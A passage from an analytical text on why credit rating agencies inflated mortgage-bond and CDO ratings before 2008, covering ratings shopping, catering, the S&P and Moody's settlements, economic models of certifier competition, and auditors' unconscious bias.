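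If slumps were local and struck each pool separately, about five of the 100 tranches would fail, and the chance of more than 20 failing would be less than one in a million. But if slumps were national, there would be a one in 20 chance that all 100 would fail together and the AAA holders would lose everything. The same national slump would cost the senior holders of an ordinary mortgage pool only 5% of their money, so the repackaging made a mistake about house prices far more damaging.

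The ratings depended on how likely the tranches were to default together, and the agencies had little evidence about this. *The CDO Machine*, by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), a panel that Congress set up in 2009, reports that Moody's lacked a useful record of past defaults, so it asked its own analysts how related they thought the different kinds of mortgage bond were. Raiter, who did not work on CDOs, testified that his group at S&P was amazed to see so many mortgages go into a CDO that the models still treated as diversified.

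In Moody's own figures, corporate bonds rated Baa, its lowest investment grade, had defaulted at an average rate of 2% over five years, compared with 24% for CDO bonds with the same rating. McDaniel told the House committee that the gap was far smaller in other periods. Still, investors who assumed that a Baa rating meant the same default risk for every type of bond were badly wrong.

### How a bank chose its agencies

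Regulations and investors' own rules generally required two ratings for a mortgage bond, and banks could choose among three big agencies. *Rating Shopping in the CMBS Market* (Cohen, 2011), a study by a Federal Reserve economist, describes how banks chose agencies for bonds backed by loans on offices, shops and hotels. The bank first sent details of the loans to all three agencies. Each agency told the bank how much protection against losses it would probably require, and the bank then hired two or three of them. The unspoken understanding was that an agency would not become much stricter once hired. An agency that the bank rejected earned little or nothing for its preliminary work.

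Suppose the three agencies ask for $20 million, $18 million and $17 million of protection on the $100 million pool. The bank has to satisfy the stricter of the two agencies it hires, so it hires the second and third and provides $18 million. Investors see that two agencies agree and never learn that the first wanted more. This practice, called ratings shopping, can mislead investors even if all three agencies gave their honest opinions. The first agency also knows it lost the job over $2 million of protection, which gives it a reason to ask for less next time.

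Banks sometimes passed over the most lenient agency. Cohen notes that investors trusted some agencies more than others. A bank that planned to put its junior tranches into a CDO also had a reason to hire the agencies that would rate the CDO, because an agency could mark down any bond in the CDO that it had not rated itself. This favoured Moody's and S&P over Fitch, which rated fewer CDOs.

The rating agencies got most of their subprime business from a few large clients. The SEC examined 642 subprime deals and found that 12 banks had arranged 80% of them. At the height of the market, the agencies charged from $50,000 to more than $1 million to rate one mortgage deal or CDO. An investment bank with dozens of deals therefore brought in far more in fees than the average issuer had paid Moody's in 1999, which was about $100,000 a year. In August 2006 an S&P employee asked in an e-mail, "How many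 millions does Morgan Stanley pay us in the greater scheme of things?"

The agencies came to depend on this work for revenue. S&P's revenue from structured finance, which included mortgage bonds and CDOs, rose from $184 million in 2002 to $561 million in 2007, nearly half of its ratings revenue that year. At Moody's, the share had passed half by 2006.

### What the agencies' staff wrote

Congressional investigators collected millions of pages from the agencies and published the most embarrassing ones, some of which were only office jokes. In the best-known exchange, from April 2007, two S&P employees discussed a deal that the agency did rate. One said that the deal was ridiculous and that the model missed half the risk. The other replied that S&P rated every deal: "It could be structured by cows, and we would rate it."

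Managers' messages about changing their standards are better evidence. In May 2004 an S&P managing director reported losing a huge mortgage deal because Moody's had asked for much less protection. He wrote that the only way to compete was "to have a paradigm shift in thinking". Three months later S&P staff arranged a meeting about adjusting the criteria for CDOs backed by real estate "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told the House committee that S&P had not rated the lost deal and that its analysts looked at rivals' methods to see if they had missed anything. Such checks are reasonable, but the director thought Moody's had ignored some of the risks.

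In March 2005 Frank Parisi, a research director at S&P, wrote that a new version of the firm's mortgage model could have come out months earlier if the staff had not needed to "massage" the subprime and Alt-A figures "to preserve market share". (Alt-A borrowers had better credit than subprime borrowers but often gave little proof of income.) Others at S&P objected to such practices, and one employee warned in June 2005 that bending the rating criteria to win a deal put the whole company at risk.

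Moody's analysts and managers also faced pressure from their superiors. The April 2011 final report of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations quotes a 2003 e-mail in which Brian Clarkson, then a senior manager in structured finance, praised a team for winning 96% of the CDO market against a target of 95%. Richard Michalek, a former analyst, testified that Clarkson told him banks considered him difficult and asked him for a reason not to fire him. Eric Kolchinsky, who had managed the subprime CDO ratings, said that managers had to explain each deal Moody's had missed if their market share fell by even a few points. In October 2007, when Moody's was already downgrading CDOs every day, the CDO managers were asked by e-mail whether a drop in market share to 94% was a reason for concern.

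People at each agency thought their rivals were more lenient. A Moody's managing director complained in March 2007 that Fitch had been urging CDO managers to drop Moody's because it was stricter. Fitch's chief executive, Stephen Joynt, replied at the hearing that his firm had the smallest share of the subprime market, which would be odd if it were the most lenient. McDaniel told his managers in September 2007 that Fitch and S&P "went nuts" in 2004 and 2005 and rated everything investment grade. He said Moody's had refused to rate some junior bonds, but nobody cared and the deals went ahead without it. These accounts were all self-serving, but the agencies were evidently used to losing business for being strict.

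### The October 2007 presentation

The fullest statement of the problem came from the top of Moody's, in *Credit Policy issues at Moody's suggested by the subprime/liquidity crisis* (McDaniel, 2007), a confidential paper for the company's directors from October 2007. Senate investigators later attributed the text to another Moody's executive, who had sent it to McDaniel, but McDaniel answered for it before the House committee as his own statement to the board.

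The paper begins by considering how three agencies would compete now that Fitch had weakened the dominance of Moody's and S&P by becoming an acceptable substitute for either in more and more markets. Ideally they would compete on the quality of their ratings, but quality takes years to measure, so price and service count for more. This alone would not have worried the company much, since most businesses have the same problem. It was more concerned that in some sectors the market "actually penalizes quality", because banks gave the work to whichever agency required the least protection for the highest rating. According to the paper, "Unchecked, competition on this basis can place the entire financial system at risk."

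Investors did not help, according to the paper, because those who already owned a bond did not want it downgraded. Moody's had left its managers to balance market share against quality. Its safeguards included assigning ratings by committee and publishing its methods, but whole committees could feel the pressure for market share, and the methods left plenty of room for judgement. The company planned further measures, including a rule that nobody with a market-share target could chair a rating committee, but the paper concedes that this "does NOT solve the problem".

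When asked about the paper a year later, McDaniel said that it described a potential conflict that Moody's had to manage, and that commercial considerations did not influence the company's ratings. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the pressure persisted in some markets. However, the paper does not identify any rating that Moody's inflated to win a deal, so it is strong evidence of the incentives but weaker evidence of how often analysts gave in to them.

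### The downgrades

House prices peaked in 2006 and then fell across the country. In July 2007, within days of each other, S&P downgraded 612 subprime bonds and Moody's downgraded 399. In October, Moody's began downgrading CDOs daily. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) reports that Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches of structured securities over 2007 and 2008, and that nearly a third of them had been AAA.

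The FCIC calculated that Moody's gave AAA ratings to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and that it eventually downgraded 83% of the securities it rated AAA that year. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the agencies later cut more than 90% of the AAA ratings on subprime mortgage bonds from 2006 and 2007 to junk (below investment grade).

A downgrade to junk only forecasts a higher risk of loss, and many downgraded mortgage bonds went on to pay most of what they owed. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig followed privately issued mortgage bonds through 2013 and found that those with AAA ratings had lost only 2.3% on average, though that is still dozens of times the loss rate investors associated with AAA. Their figures leave out CDOs, where repackaging made losses much worse. Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1 defaulted within about six months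 of getting its ratings. An S&P analyst had written in April 2007 that it was "likely not to perform", but S&P and Moody's both rated it anyway.

The downgrades themselves did harm. Funds whose rules required investment-grade holdings had to sell the downgraded securities, and there were few buyers. Banks that had kept AAA tranches for themselves could no longer tell what those tranches were worth.

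### Honest error or leniency?

The agencies argued that they had made an honest mistake about house prices. Sharma told the House committee that S&P had tested for a fall in prices, but not for one as severe as what happened. The record had given them reason for confidence, since S&P upgraded about seven American mortgage bonds for every one it downgraded between 1994 and 2006. McDaniel said that the first monthly data on loans from 2006 had looked almost exactly like the data from the mild recession of 2001, which the bonds could easily have survived. The confidential paper similarly suggests that after 24 successful years of rating mortgage bonds, managers mistook good luck for skill and only fine-tuned their methods.

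Much of this is true. Jerome Fons, a former Moody's managing director who blamed the failure largely on ratings shopping, also testified that no good model of subprime loans existed. Banks and investors with their own money at stake believed in the bonds too. An agency that did not care about its fees could have made the same mistake about house prices.

Evidence of negligence complicates the rating agencies' defence. Raiter said his team at S&P had built two better versions of its mortgage model, using data on 2.5 million and 10 million loans, but S&P never released them because management wanted to keep costs down. Sharma replied that analysts had tested a model Raiter proposed and found it less reliable, and that S&P had updated the existing one eight times since he left. Without the test results, it is hard to say who was right. But in July 2006 S&P's updated model required 40% more protection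 on subprime bonds, so a pool that had needed $20 million would now need $28 million. S&P applied this to new deals but decided not to retest the bonds it had already rated. Moody's did not retest its old bonds either. An S&P e-mail quoted someone as saying that Moody's lacked the staff to review thousands of deals, but the industry's operating margins averaged 53%, so it could have afforded to hire more people.

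This evidence doesn't fully separate error from leniency, because an agency can underspend on analysis or be complacent without trying to please a client. A better test is to compare the ratings an agency's own model produced with the ratings the agency issued. If the agency made its modeling mistakes in good faith, the issued ratings should still match the model's output.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, used the outputs of one leading agency's model to calculate how large an AAA tranche it would allow in each of 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. The AAA tranches that the agency approved were on average 12.1% larger, according to an earlier draft by Griffin and Tang. The likely legitimate reasons for overruling the model, such as an unusually capable CDO manager, explained little of the difference. The agency made its biggest adjustments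 where the model allowed the smallest AAA tranches, as one would expect if it were bringing weak deals up to the size that banks wanted. The CDOs that the analysts favoured also suffered worse downgrades than the others, when they should have held up at least as well if the analysts had known something that the model missed.

Within a single agency, the staff who rated new CDOs brought in the fees, while a separate surveillance department monitored the bonds afterwards and had much less to gain from pleasing a bank. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, found that the rating staff used more favourable assumptions than the surveillance staff. Changes in the CDOs' contents, delays between the two reports and the market's collapse in 2007 did not account for the gap. If the rating staff had followed surveillance's procedures, about a fifth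 of the CDOs would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's main test. Both departments worked for the same company during the same housing boom, so a shared mistake about house prices cannot explain the difference.

Yet a 12% smaller tranche would not have saved the holders of a CDO in which nearly all the assets failed. The mistake about house prices probably caused more of the losses than favours for particular clients did. Leniency made that mistake worse and gave the agencies a reason not to look for it.

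### Falling protection in commercial mortgage bonds

Bonds backed by offices, shops and hotels can be used to check these results, because each pool had at most a few hundred loans and the agencies assessed the properties themselves. Cohen studied about $645 billion of these bonds. The protection the agencies required for an AAA rating fell steeply between 2001 and the end of 2004, then stayed at around 12% of the pool until 2007.

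The agencies knew the loans were not getting safer. Lenders reported that their loans averaged just under 70% of the properties' value throughout the period. But the agencies published their own, steadily more pessimistic valuations in reports to investors, and by 2006 and 2007 these put the average loan at more than 100% of the property's value. Each extra percentage point in the lenders' loan-to-value figure was associated with nearly half a percentage point more protection in 2001 to 2003, but less than a tenth of a point by 2006 and 2007.

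One innocent explanation is that the agencies had come to trust these bonds because they had performed well. To test whether competition played a part, Cohen looked at Fitch's share of deals in the previous three months, which should not affect a bond's risk. When that share was about ten percentage points higher, the protection on new AAA bonds was about 0.3 percentage points lower in 2004 and 2005 and 0.24 points lower in 2006 and 2007. Bonds rated by Fitch and only one of its rivals had about half a percentage point less protection than those rated by Moody's and S&P.

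These effects are small compared with protection of 12%, although 0.3 of a percentage point on a $1 billion deal adds $3 million of AAA bonds. Cohen could not tell whether banks were picking the more lenient agency or the agencies were loosening their standards to compete. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found some evidence of loosening on CDOs, where Moody's and S&P each went beyond its own model when the other's assumptions were more lenient.

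### The settlements

The Justice Department sued S&P in 2013, accusing it of defrauding investors by claiming that its ratings were independent. S&P called the suit retaliation for downgrading U.S. debt in 2011. In February 2015 it settled with the department, 19 states and the District of Columbia for $1.375 billion, and conceded that the evidence did not support that claim. It did not admit to breaking the law, but it signed a statement of facts acknowledging that concern for its business with the banks had partly guided its decisions about testing and releasing updates to its CDO model.

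In January 2017, Moody's agreed to pay almost $864 million to settle with the Justice Department, 21 states and the District of Columbia, also without admitting any violation. It acknowledged that it had rated some securities by a more lenient standard than its published one and had not told the public about the difference.

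## The view that client-paid rivals compete by leniency

When Moody's raised its standards for commercial mortgage bonds, its share of new deals fell from 75% to 25%, according to a 2007 newspaper report cited in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015). The banks selling the bonds had no reason to reward Moody's for being more careful, and they could still get ratings from agencies with looser standards. People who think competition made ratings worse see this as the normal result whenever clients choose who evaluates them.

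The theory behind this view needs surprisingly little dishonesty. Published ratings can come out too high even if every agency gives its honest opinion.

### Honest agencies and inflated ratings

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Did Asset Complexity Trigger Ratings Bias?*, assume that agencies rate as accurately as they can. Each agency makes mistakes, but it is as likely to be too strict as too lenient, and its mistakes are unrelated to its rivals'. In their model, the issuer sees all the ratings and publishes only the highest.

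Suppose a bond deserves an A, and each of two agencies is equally likely to rate it A-plus or A-minus. A quarter of the time both say A-minus, and the issuer has to accept a rating one notch too low. The rest of the time at least one says A-plus, and investors see only that rating, which is one notch too high. The published rating is therefore half a notch too high on average. With a third agency, the chance that all of them say A-minus falls to one in eight, and the average error rises to three quarters of a notch.

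Real errors vary in size. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one notch, about two thirds of ratings fall within a notch of the truth, and two agencies' ratings differ by 1.13 notches on average. The higher rating is half that distance above their midpoint, and the midpoint is correct on average, so the published rating is about 0.56 notches too high. With three agencies, the bias is 0.85 notches. The bias grows in proportion to the size of the errors, as the table shows.

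| Agencies the issuer consults | Bias if the standard deviation is 0.25 notches | Bias if it is 1 notch | Bias if it is 2 notches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 1.16 | 2.33 |

The second agency does the most harm, and each further one adds less. Skreta and Veldkamp point out that a new agency makes no difference if issuers don't consult it. But competition may lower the price of ratings, which would encourage issuers to collect more of them.

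### Why complicated bonds make it worse

Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, and for most of that time upgrades were more common than downgrades. If shopping inflates ratings, it is odd that the problem took 30 years to appear. Skreta and Veldkamp think it appeared when the assets being rated became more complex.

Agencies nearly always agree about a simple bond, so an issuer gains little by hiding the lower rating. It also loses something, because investors are less uncertain about a bond that two agencies have rated and will pay more for it. Suppose the second rating's reassurance is worth as much to the issuer as a rating a quarter of a notch higher, and that investors who see two ratings go by the average. Hiding the lower rating then raises the bond's apparent quality by half the gap between the two, so the issuer benefits only if the gap is more than half a notch. The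 gap is almost never that large if the agencies' errors have a standard deviation of a tenth of a notch, but it is 72% of the time if the standard deviation is a full notch.

Shopping could therefore stay rare for decades and then spread quickly once banks began selling products that were hard to rate. Sales of CDOs backed by other securitized debt grew from less than $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006. Skreta and Veldkamp add that an issuer who shops has a reason to make its next product more complicated, because the agencies will disagree more and the issuer will have a wider range of ratings to choose from.

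This explains the timing well, but the effect is too small to explain the collapse. A bond that falls from AAA to junk drops at least ten notches. For the highest of three honest ratings to be ten notches too high on average, the agencies' errors would need a standard deviation of about 12 notches, which is more than half the scale. All the agencies also made the same mistake about house prices, and an issuer can't gain by choosing among agencies that are wrong in the same way.

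Mortgage bonds usually needed two ratings, which should have limited the damage further. A bank that consults three agencies and must satisfy two of them depends on the middle rating, which is correct on average if the agencies are honest. More agencies would bring the bias back, since the second-highest of five ratings is about half a notch too high. But there were only three big agencies, so honest disagreement should not have inflated mortgage ratings much. Critics who blame competition must therefore show that the agencies themselves became more lenient.

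### If investors know about the shopping

Investors who know that an issuer consulted two agencies and published the higher rating can subtract 0.56 notches and pay the right price on average. Skreta and Veldkamp accept that such shopping distorts prices only when buyers are unaware of it. They thought investors before 2008 had concluded from years of simple bonds that ratings were unbiased, and would keep believing this until enough bonds had failed.

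Some investors allow for inflated ratings. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* (Kronlund, 2019) found signs of ratings shopping in ordinary corporate bonds, mostly complex ones that were hard to rate. Issuers often delayed a less favourable rating until after they had sold the bond. Bonds with inflated ratings were more likely to default, but their buyers had demanded higher yields from the start.

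Even if investors discount ratings correctly, the problem remains, because they can't tell which issuers are hiding a rating. Sangiorgi and Spatt showed this with a model in which the agencies are honest and investors make no systematic mistakes. If investors can see which agencies an issuer has approached, the issuer has to publish every rating, because investors will assume any missing one is bad. If they can't see this, a single good rating might mean that the issuer asked only one agency, or that it asked two and hid the second rating.

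Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a 60% chance of success. It returns $150 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so it is worth $90 million on average, and nobody should fund it without more information. Two agencies each predict the outcome correctly 80% of the time. One good rating raises the estimated chance of success to 86% and the project's expected value to about $129 million. If the second agency gives a bad rating, the two ratings cancel out and the expected value falls back to $90 million.

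Now suppose that half the issuers with a good first rating also get a rating from the second agency, and hide it if it is bad. Investors who see one good rating can work out that there is a 22% chance of a hidden bad one, so they will pay $120 million, which is a fair price on average. But an issuer hiding a bad rating knows that its project is worth only $90 million. It can still build the project for $100 million, sell it for $120 million and keep the difference, even though the project costs more than it is worth.

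Issuers who asked for only one rating also lose money. Their projects are worth $129 million but sell for $120 million, because they can't prove that they aren't hiding another rating. Many will buy a second rating in the hope of showing two good ones. Sangiorgi and Spatt found that issuers as a whole end up worse off, while the agencies collect extra fees.

Their remedy is to make issuers disclose every preliminary rating they receive. The SEC proposed such a rule in 2009 but did not adopt it. Skreta and Veldkamp doubted that a disclosure rule would work, because it is hard to say when informal advice becomes a rating. A bank could also make a small change to a bond after a bad preliminary rating and then argue that the rating applied to a different bond.

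### When an agency inflates its own ratings

In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) drop the assumption that agencies are honest. In their model, an issuer has a bond that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good bond never defaults and a bad one sometimes does. The agency announces its fee, studies the bond and forms a private opinion that is usually right. It then offers the issuer a rating, which the issuer pays for only if it chooses to publish it. No issuer would pay to publish a bad rating, so the agency earns a fee only by giving a good one.

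There are two kinds of investors. Sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives, though they can't see its private opinion. Trusting investors take any published rating at face value. Both will buy one unit of a bond they know nothing about, or two units of a bond they believe is good. A good rating therefore lets the issuer sell more to trusting investors, so the agency can charge more when there are more of them.

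Concern for its reputation holds the agency back. If the bond defaults, investors find out whether the agency privately thought the bond was bad. If it did, they ignore its ratings from then on, and it loses all its future profits. An agency that made an honest mistake loses nothing.

The agency inflates a rating when the fee is larger than the expected loss of reputation. In the earlier inequality, the fee is *g* and future profits are *L*, so the agency stays honest only while *p* × *L* is greater than *g*. The chance of exposure, *p*, is the chance that the agency was right to think the bond was bad, multiplied by the chance that a bad bond defaults. Suppose the agency's opinions are right 90% of the time, bad bonds default 20% of the time, and its future profits are worth $2 million. A false rating then has an 18% chance of exposure and an expected cost of $360,000, so an agency that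 charges $300,000 will rate the bond honestly.

In a boom, bad bonds might default only 10% of the time. The expected cost of lying then falls to $180,000, so the same agency inflates the rating for the same fee. More investors may also trust the ratings when few bonds are failing, which raises the fee. Bolton and colleagues therefore expected the worst ratings at the top of a boom, which is when the agencies issued them. They also expected agencies to favour their biggest clients, because they bring in more fees.

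### Why two agencies can do worse than one

In this model, an honest agency does more good alone than alongside an honest competitor. Two opinions contain more information than one, but the issuer decides how much of it investors receive.

If agencies are right 90% of the time, a single agency rating 100 good bonds and 100 bad ones gives good ratings to 90 of the good bonds and 10 of the bad ones. With two agencies, a bond needs a good rating from only one of them, so 99 of the good bonds and 19 of the bad ones get one. The second agency therefore adds nine good bonds and nine bad ones. Bolton and colleagues assume that it isn't worth buying two units of a bond with an even chance of being bad, but trusting investors buy two when they see a good rating.

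Sophisticated investors lose as well. They realise that a bond with only one rating probably failed to get another. They would still buy one unit at a low price, but they buy none because the issuer sets a high price aimed at trusting investors.

Two honest agencies still do better than one dishonest agency, so competition would help if it made agencies more honest. A competitor lowers the fee an agency can charge, so the agency gains less from a false rating, but it also lowers the agency's expected future profits, so the agency has less to lose. If the fee falls from $300,000 to $150,000 and future profits fall from $2 million to $1 million, both halve and the agency makes the same choice as before. Bolton and colleagues tested this in a simple two-period version of the model, where the agency's reputation is worth whatever it could earn in the second period. A competitor reduced the gain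 and the loss in the same proportion, so it never turned dishonest agencies into honest ones. They admit that a model with a longer future might give a different answer.

In the model, the harm comes from letting issuers choose which ratings to buy and publish. If issuers must buy and publish both, each agency earns its fee whatever rating it gives, so it has no reason to lie, and investors benefit from two opinions. The same three economists had found, in a 2007 model of banks advising customers on the banks' own products, that competition always reduced overselling. In that model, customers could choose whose advice to follow.

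The theory also depends heavily on investors trusting ratings. If all investors were sophisticated, an inflated rating would sell no extra bonds and no issuer would pay for it. Bolton and colleagues cite a study by Manuel Adelino of the yields that buyers accepted on new mortgage bonds. Below AAA, riskier bonds paid higher yields from the start, so their buyers evidently knew something beyond the rating. Among AAA bonds, yields did not predict which ones would later do badly. AAA buyers may have trusted the rating, or they may have looked carefully and made the same mistake as the agencies.

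### Shopping or catering?

In Skreta and Veldkamp's account, the agencies keep to their standards and the issuer shops for the most lenient one. In catering, by contrast, an agency loosens its own standard to match a rival's more favourable opinion. The difference matters for policy. If issuers are only shopping, investors could undo the damage by finding out which agencies an issuer had approached. That wouldn't help against catering, because the stricter agency has changed its opinion before anyone can read it.

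Griffin, Nickerson and Tang tried to tell the two apart in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* They began with 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, whose AAA tranches were worth $1.8 trillion. If banks were shopping among honest agencies, CDOs with two AAA ratings should be safer than those with only one, because the other agency had probably refused to give the single-rated CDOs AAA.

Investors seem to have reasoned this way. They demanded about 0.05 percentage points more interest on AAA tranches that only one of Moody's and S&P had rated. In the smaller set of deals with full price data, the gap was 0.04 points, which still made a second rating worth about $1.5 million to the issuer of an average CDO, compared with a typical fee of about $500,000.

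But after adjusting for the year and the type of assets, the odds of a formal default were about 0.3 to 0.4 times as high for CDOs rated by just one of the two agencies as for those rated by both. The second AAA rating that investors had paid extra for did not indicate greater safety. Only about 11% of the deals were in the first group, however, and they may have differed in ways the adjustments missed.

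The agencies' own calculations are better evidence. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang had the assumptions that Moody's and S&P each used for 716 CDOs. The agencies' estimates of how likely the assets were to default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how closely the defaults would be linked differed by 57%. In the same model, these assumptions produced AAA tranches that differed in size by about 10%. Yet in the larger sample, among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave AAA to 96% by value.

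Moody's and S&P reached agreement by departing from their models. When Moody's model allowed an AAA tranche 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P approved one about 7% larger than its own model allowed. In the reverse case, Moody's went about 3.5% beyond its model. The agencies did not discuss deals with each other, but the bank could tell one what the other had said, and it could threaten to leave. Eric Kolchinsky told the FCIC that while running Moody's subprime CDO ratings he had managed to refuse only one deal, an especially doubtful one, and the banker got his two AAA ratings by bringing in another agency.

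Later downgrades suggest that the agencies made these adjustments to win deals. Both agencies later made deeper cuts to the CDOs they had adjusted most, the same pattern that Griffin and Tang had found at a single agency. Where S&P had at first thought a CDO's assets riskier than Moody's did, S&P also later made the larger downgrades, so it seems to have returned to its original opinion once it no longer had to win the deal. An agency that learns its rival is more optimistic might reasonably change its mind because it wonders whether it has missed something, but this explanation fits the later downgrades less well.

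This is strong evidence of catering, but it doesn't rule out shopping, since an agency has no reason to cater unless the bank can go elsewhere. Benmelech and Dlugosz, by contrast, found that tranches with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded, as the shopping theory predicts. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang reply that the earlier study looked at the bonds inside the CDOs instead of the CDOs' own tranches, and that its data stopped in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. When they limited their own test to CDOs of the same type, they still found that the ones with two ratings did worse.

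After the crisis, the European Union required issuers of securitized bonds to get at least two ratings. Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior*, studied 12,469 European tranches issued between 1998 and 2018. Before the reforms, investors treated perfect agreement among the agencies as a warning sign and demanded more interest. Afterwards they did not, which suggests that they had stopped worrying about catering. Signs of shopping remained, especially in tranches with fewer ratings, perhaps because an issuer that consults three agencies can still withhold one rating. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers measured investors' fears rather than the agencies' behavior. They also can't separate the effect of the new rules from that of the crisis.

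### Auditors who don't know they are biased

Audit clients have less opportunity to shop in this way. A company normally publishes one audit opinion a year from one firm, and changing auditors attracts attention, so the pressure falls mainly on its current auditor. Some psychologists think this pressure affects even auditors who are trying to be honest.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals with a conflict of interest often don't notice how far it has compromised them. They call this process "moral seduction". Over the years an auditor faces hundreds of small questions, such as whether a customer will pay a disputed bill, but rarely a plain choice between the truth and a fee. Many of these questions have more than one defensible answer, and an auditor who likes the client and hopes to keep it will tend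 to find the client's answer more convincing.

In 2002, Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment in the *Harvard Business Review*. They gave students the same complicated facts about a fictional company that was up for sale and asked them what it was worth. Each student played the buyer, the seller, the buyer's auditor or the seller's auditor. The sellers valued the company more highly than the buyers did, and the auditors' public valuations favoured their clients.

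To test whether the students acting as auditors were just doing what they thought their clients wanted, the researchers also asked them for a private estimate of the company's true value, as impartial experts would judge it, and promised to reward them for accuracy. The sellers' auditors still gave estimates about 30% higher on average than the buyers' auditors did. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, similarly found that participants' private judgments matched their biased public ones, and concluded that the participants believed what they were saying.

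If this is right, it undermines the usual case for relying on reputation. A threat to an expert's good name deters leniency only if the expert knows he is being lenient. An auditor who sincerely thinks the accounts are fair will see no risk in signing them, however large *L* is. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore therefore thought heavier penalties would not solve the problem. According to a summary of their article by Management And Accounting Web, they also doubted that stricter accounting rules would help, because very little ambiguity is enough to bias a judgment. They warned that making auditors disclose their conflicts could even increase the bias. Teaching people about the bias isn't much of a cure either. Moore has said that participants became very suspicious of others without thinking they were biased themselves.

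An obvious objection is that the classroom experiment was unlike a real audit. The students worked alone and briefly, on a question with no right answer. A real auditor has to gather evidence and write down the reasons for each decision. A second partner reviews the work, specialists advise on difficult points, and a bad mistake can lead to a lawsuit or the loss of a licence. These safeguards exist partly because people make biased judgments, and the experiment included none of them. It shows that the bias is easy to produce, but its 30% figure can't be used to estimate how far real accounts are wrong.

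But the students had no real client either. They had never met the seller, would earn nothing from pleasing him and would not see him again. Duncan's team at Andersen had worked with Enron for years and expected to continue. Andersen also had most of the safeguards but still approved the Raptors.

Unconscious bias explains only part of what happened at Andersen. Duncan and his colleagues knew that Enron's accounting was aggressive, but they may not have seen how much the client's wishes had affected their view of what was acceptable.

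The psychological argument also has less bearing on competition than the economic models do. An auditor with no competitors would still grow close to a company that paid its fees and worked beside it every day. Competitors make the bias worse only if the auditor fears losing the client to one of them, and the experiment included no competitors.

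## The view that there were too few rivals, protected by law

Enron could choose among five giant audit firms in 2001, and a bank selling mortgage bonds in 2006 could choose among three big rating agencies. Some economists and lawyers think this was hardly competition, because newcomers found it very hard to join either group. They want to let in more competitors and repeal the rules that force people to use the existing ones.

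### What a lone certifier can get away with

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied a certifier with no competitors. Sellers know the quality of what they sell, but buyers don't. The certifier can find out the quality and decides how much to tell buyers. Lizzeri showed that in many such markets the certifier does best by revealing only whether the quality is above some minimum, and that it can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

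Suppose 100 sellers each own one bond, and the bonds' true values are spread evenly from $0 to $100. If the certifier publishes the exact value of every bond it tests, owners of poor bonds have no reason to pay. Its most profitable fee is $25. Owners of bonds worth more than $50 pay it, and the certifier collects $1,250. The others sell without a certificate for an average of $25.

Now suppose the certifier gives the same certificate to everyone who pays, and buyers assume that a bond without one is worthless. Buyers offer $50 for a certified bond because that is the average value. Every seller will pay almost $50 for a certificate, since an uncertified bond would sell for nothing. The certifier collects nearly $5,000, and buyers learn nothing. Lizzeri's result includes a minimum standard because, in a market where some products would harm their buyers, the certifier would reject those products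 to keep them from lowering the price of all the others.

A competitor can undermine this arrangement by offering to publish a bond's exact value for $10. The owner of an $80 bond can then keep $70, so she switches, and so do the other owners of good bonds. This lowers the average value of the bonds that stay with the first certifier, so the owners of the best remaining bonds leave too. Even if the first certifier charged nothing, only owners of bonds worth less than $20 would stay. If competition pushes the fee towards zero, buyers learn the value of nearly every bond.

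In Lizzeri's model, certifiers never lie, and testing costs them nothing. They commit in advance to a disclosure policy that buyers know. The owner of a $20 bond therefore can't shop for a certifier that will call it an $80 bond. An issuer could do that in the model of Bolton and colleagues, where competition did harm. In both models, competition gives sellers more of what they want, but in Lizzeri's a seller can buy only a more informative opinion, not a false one.

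Lizzeri also took the quality of the goods as fixed. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that a certifier that reveals nothing is hard to corrupt, since nobody would bribe it for the same certificate everyone else gets. But if quality costs money to produce, sellers will not provide it unless buyers can recognize it. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found that a certifier raises quality, though not to the level that fully informed buyers would get.

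### Selling permission

The lone certifier prospers only if buyers treat a missing certificate as a very bad sign. Buyers might not do this on their own, since a good company could reasonably refuse to pay for a certificate that gives them no information. Regulation can make it hard for companies to refuse by requiring a rating to sell to banks and other regulated buyers.

This is the regulatory licence that Partnoy described. An agency with this licence sells regulatory permission as well as information. In 2001, for example, American bank regulators based the amount of capital, or shareholders' money that can absorb losses, that banks needed for mortgage bonds on the bonds' ratings. A bank with $100 million of ordinary home loans needed about $4 million of capital. If it swapped them for AAA bonds backed by similar loans, it needed only $1.6 million. Its capital requirement fell by $2.4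 million whether or not the AAA rating was right.

An agency with a licence can therefore survive a loss of trust. Suppose a rating saves an issuer $500,000 a year in interest, with $200,000 coming from the information in the rating and $300,000 from access to regulated buyers. If a scandal convinces investors that the information is worthless, the issuer will still pay up to $300,000 a year for the rating. In the inequality from the reputation argument, *L* covers only the business that depends on investors' trust. Moody's revenue fell after 2007 but had passed its 2007 level by 2011.

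The economist Lawrence White made a similar case in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2010. He argued that regulators had in effect left a few private firms to judge which bonds were safe. This put the firms at the centre of the bond market and made their mistakes much more dangerous.

### The closed list

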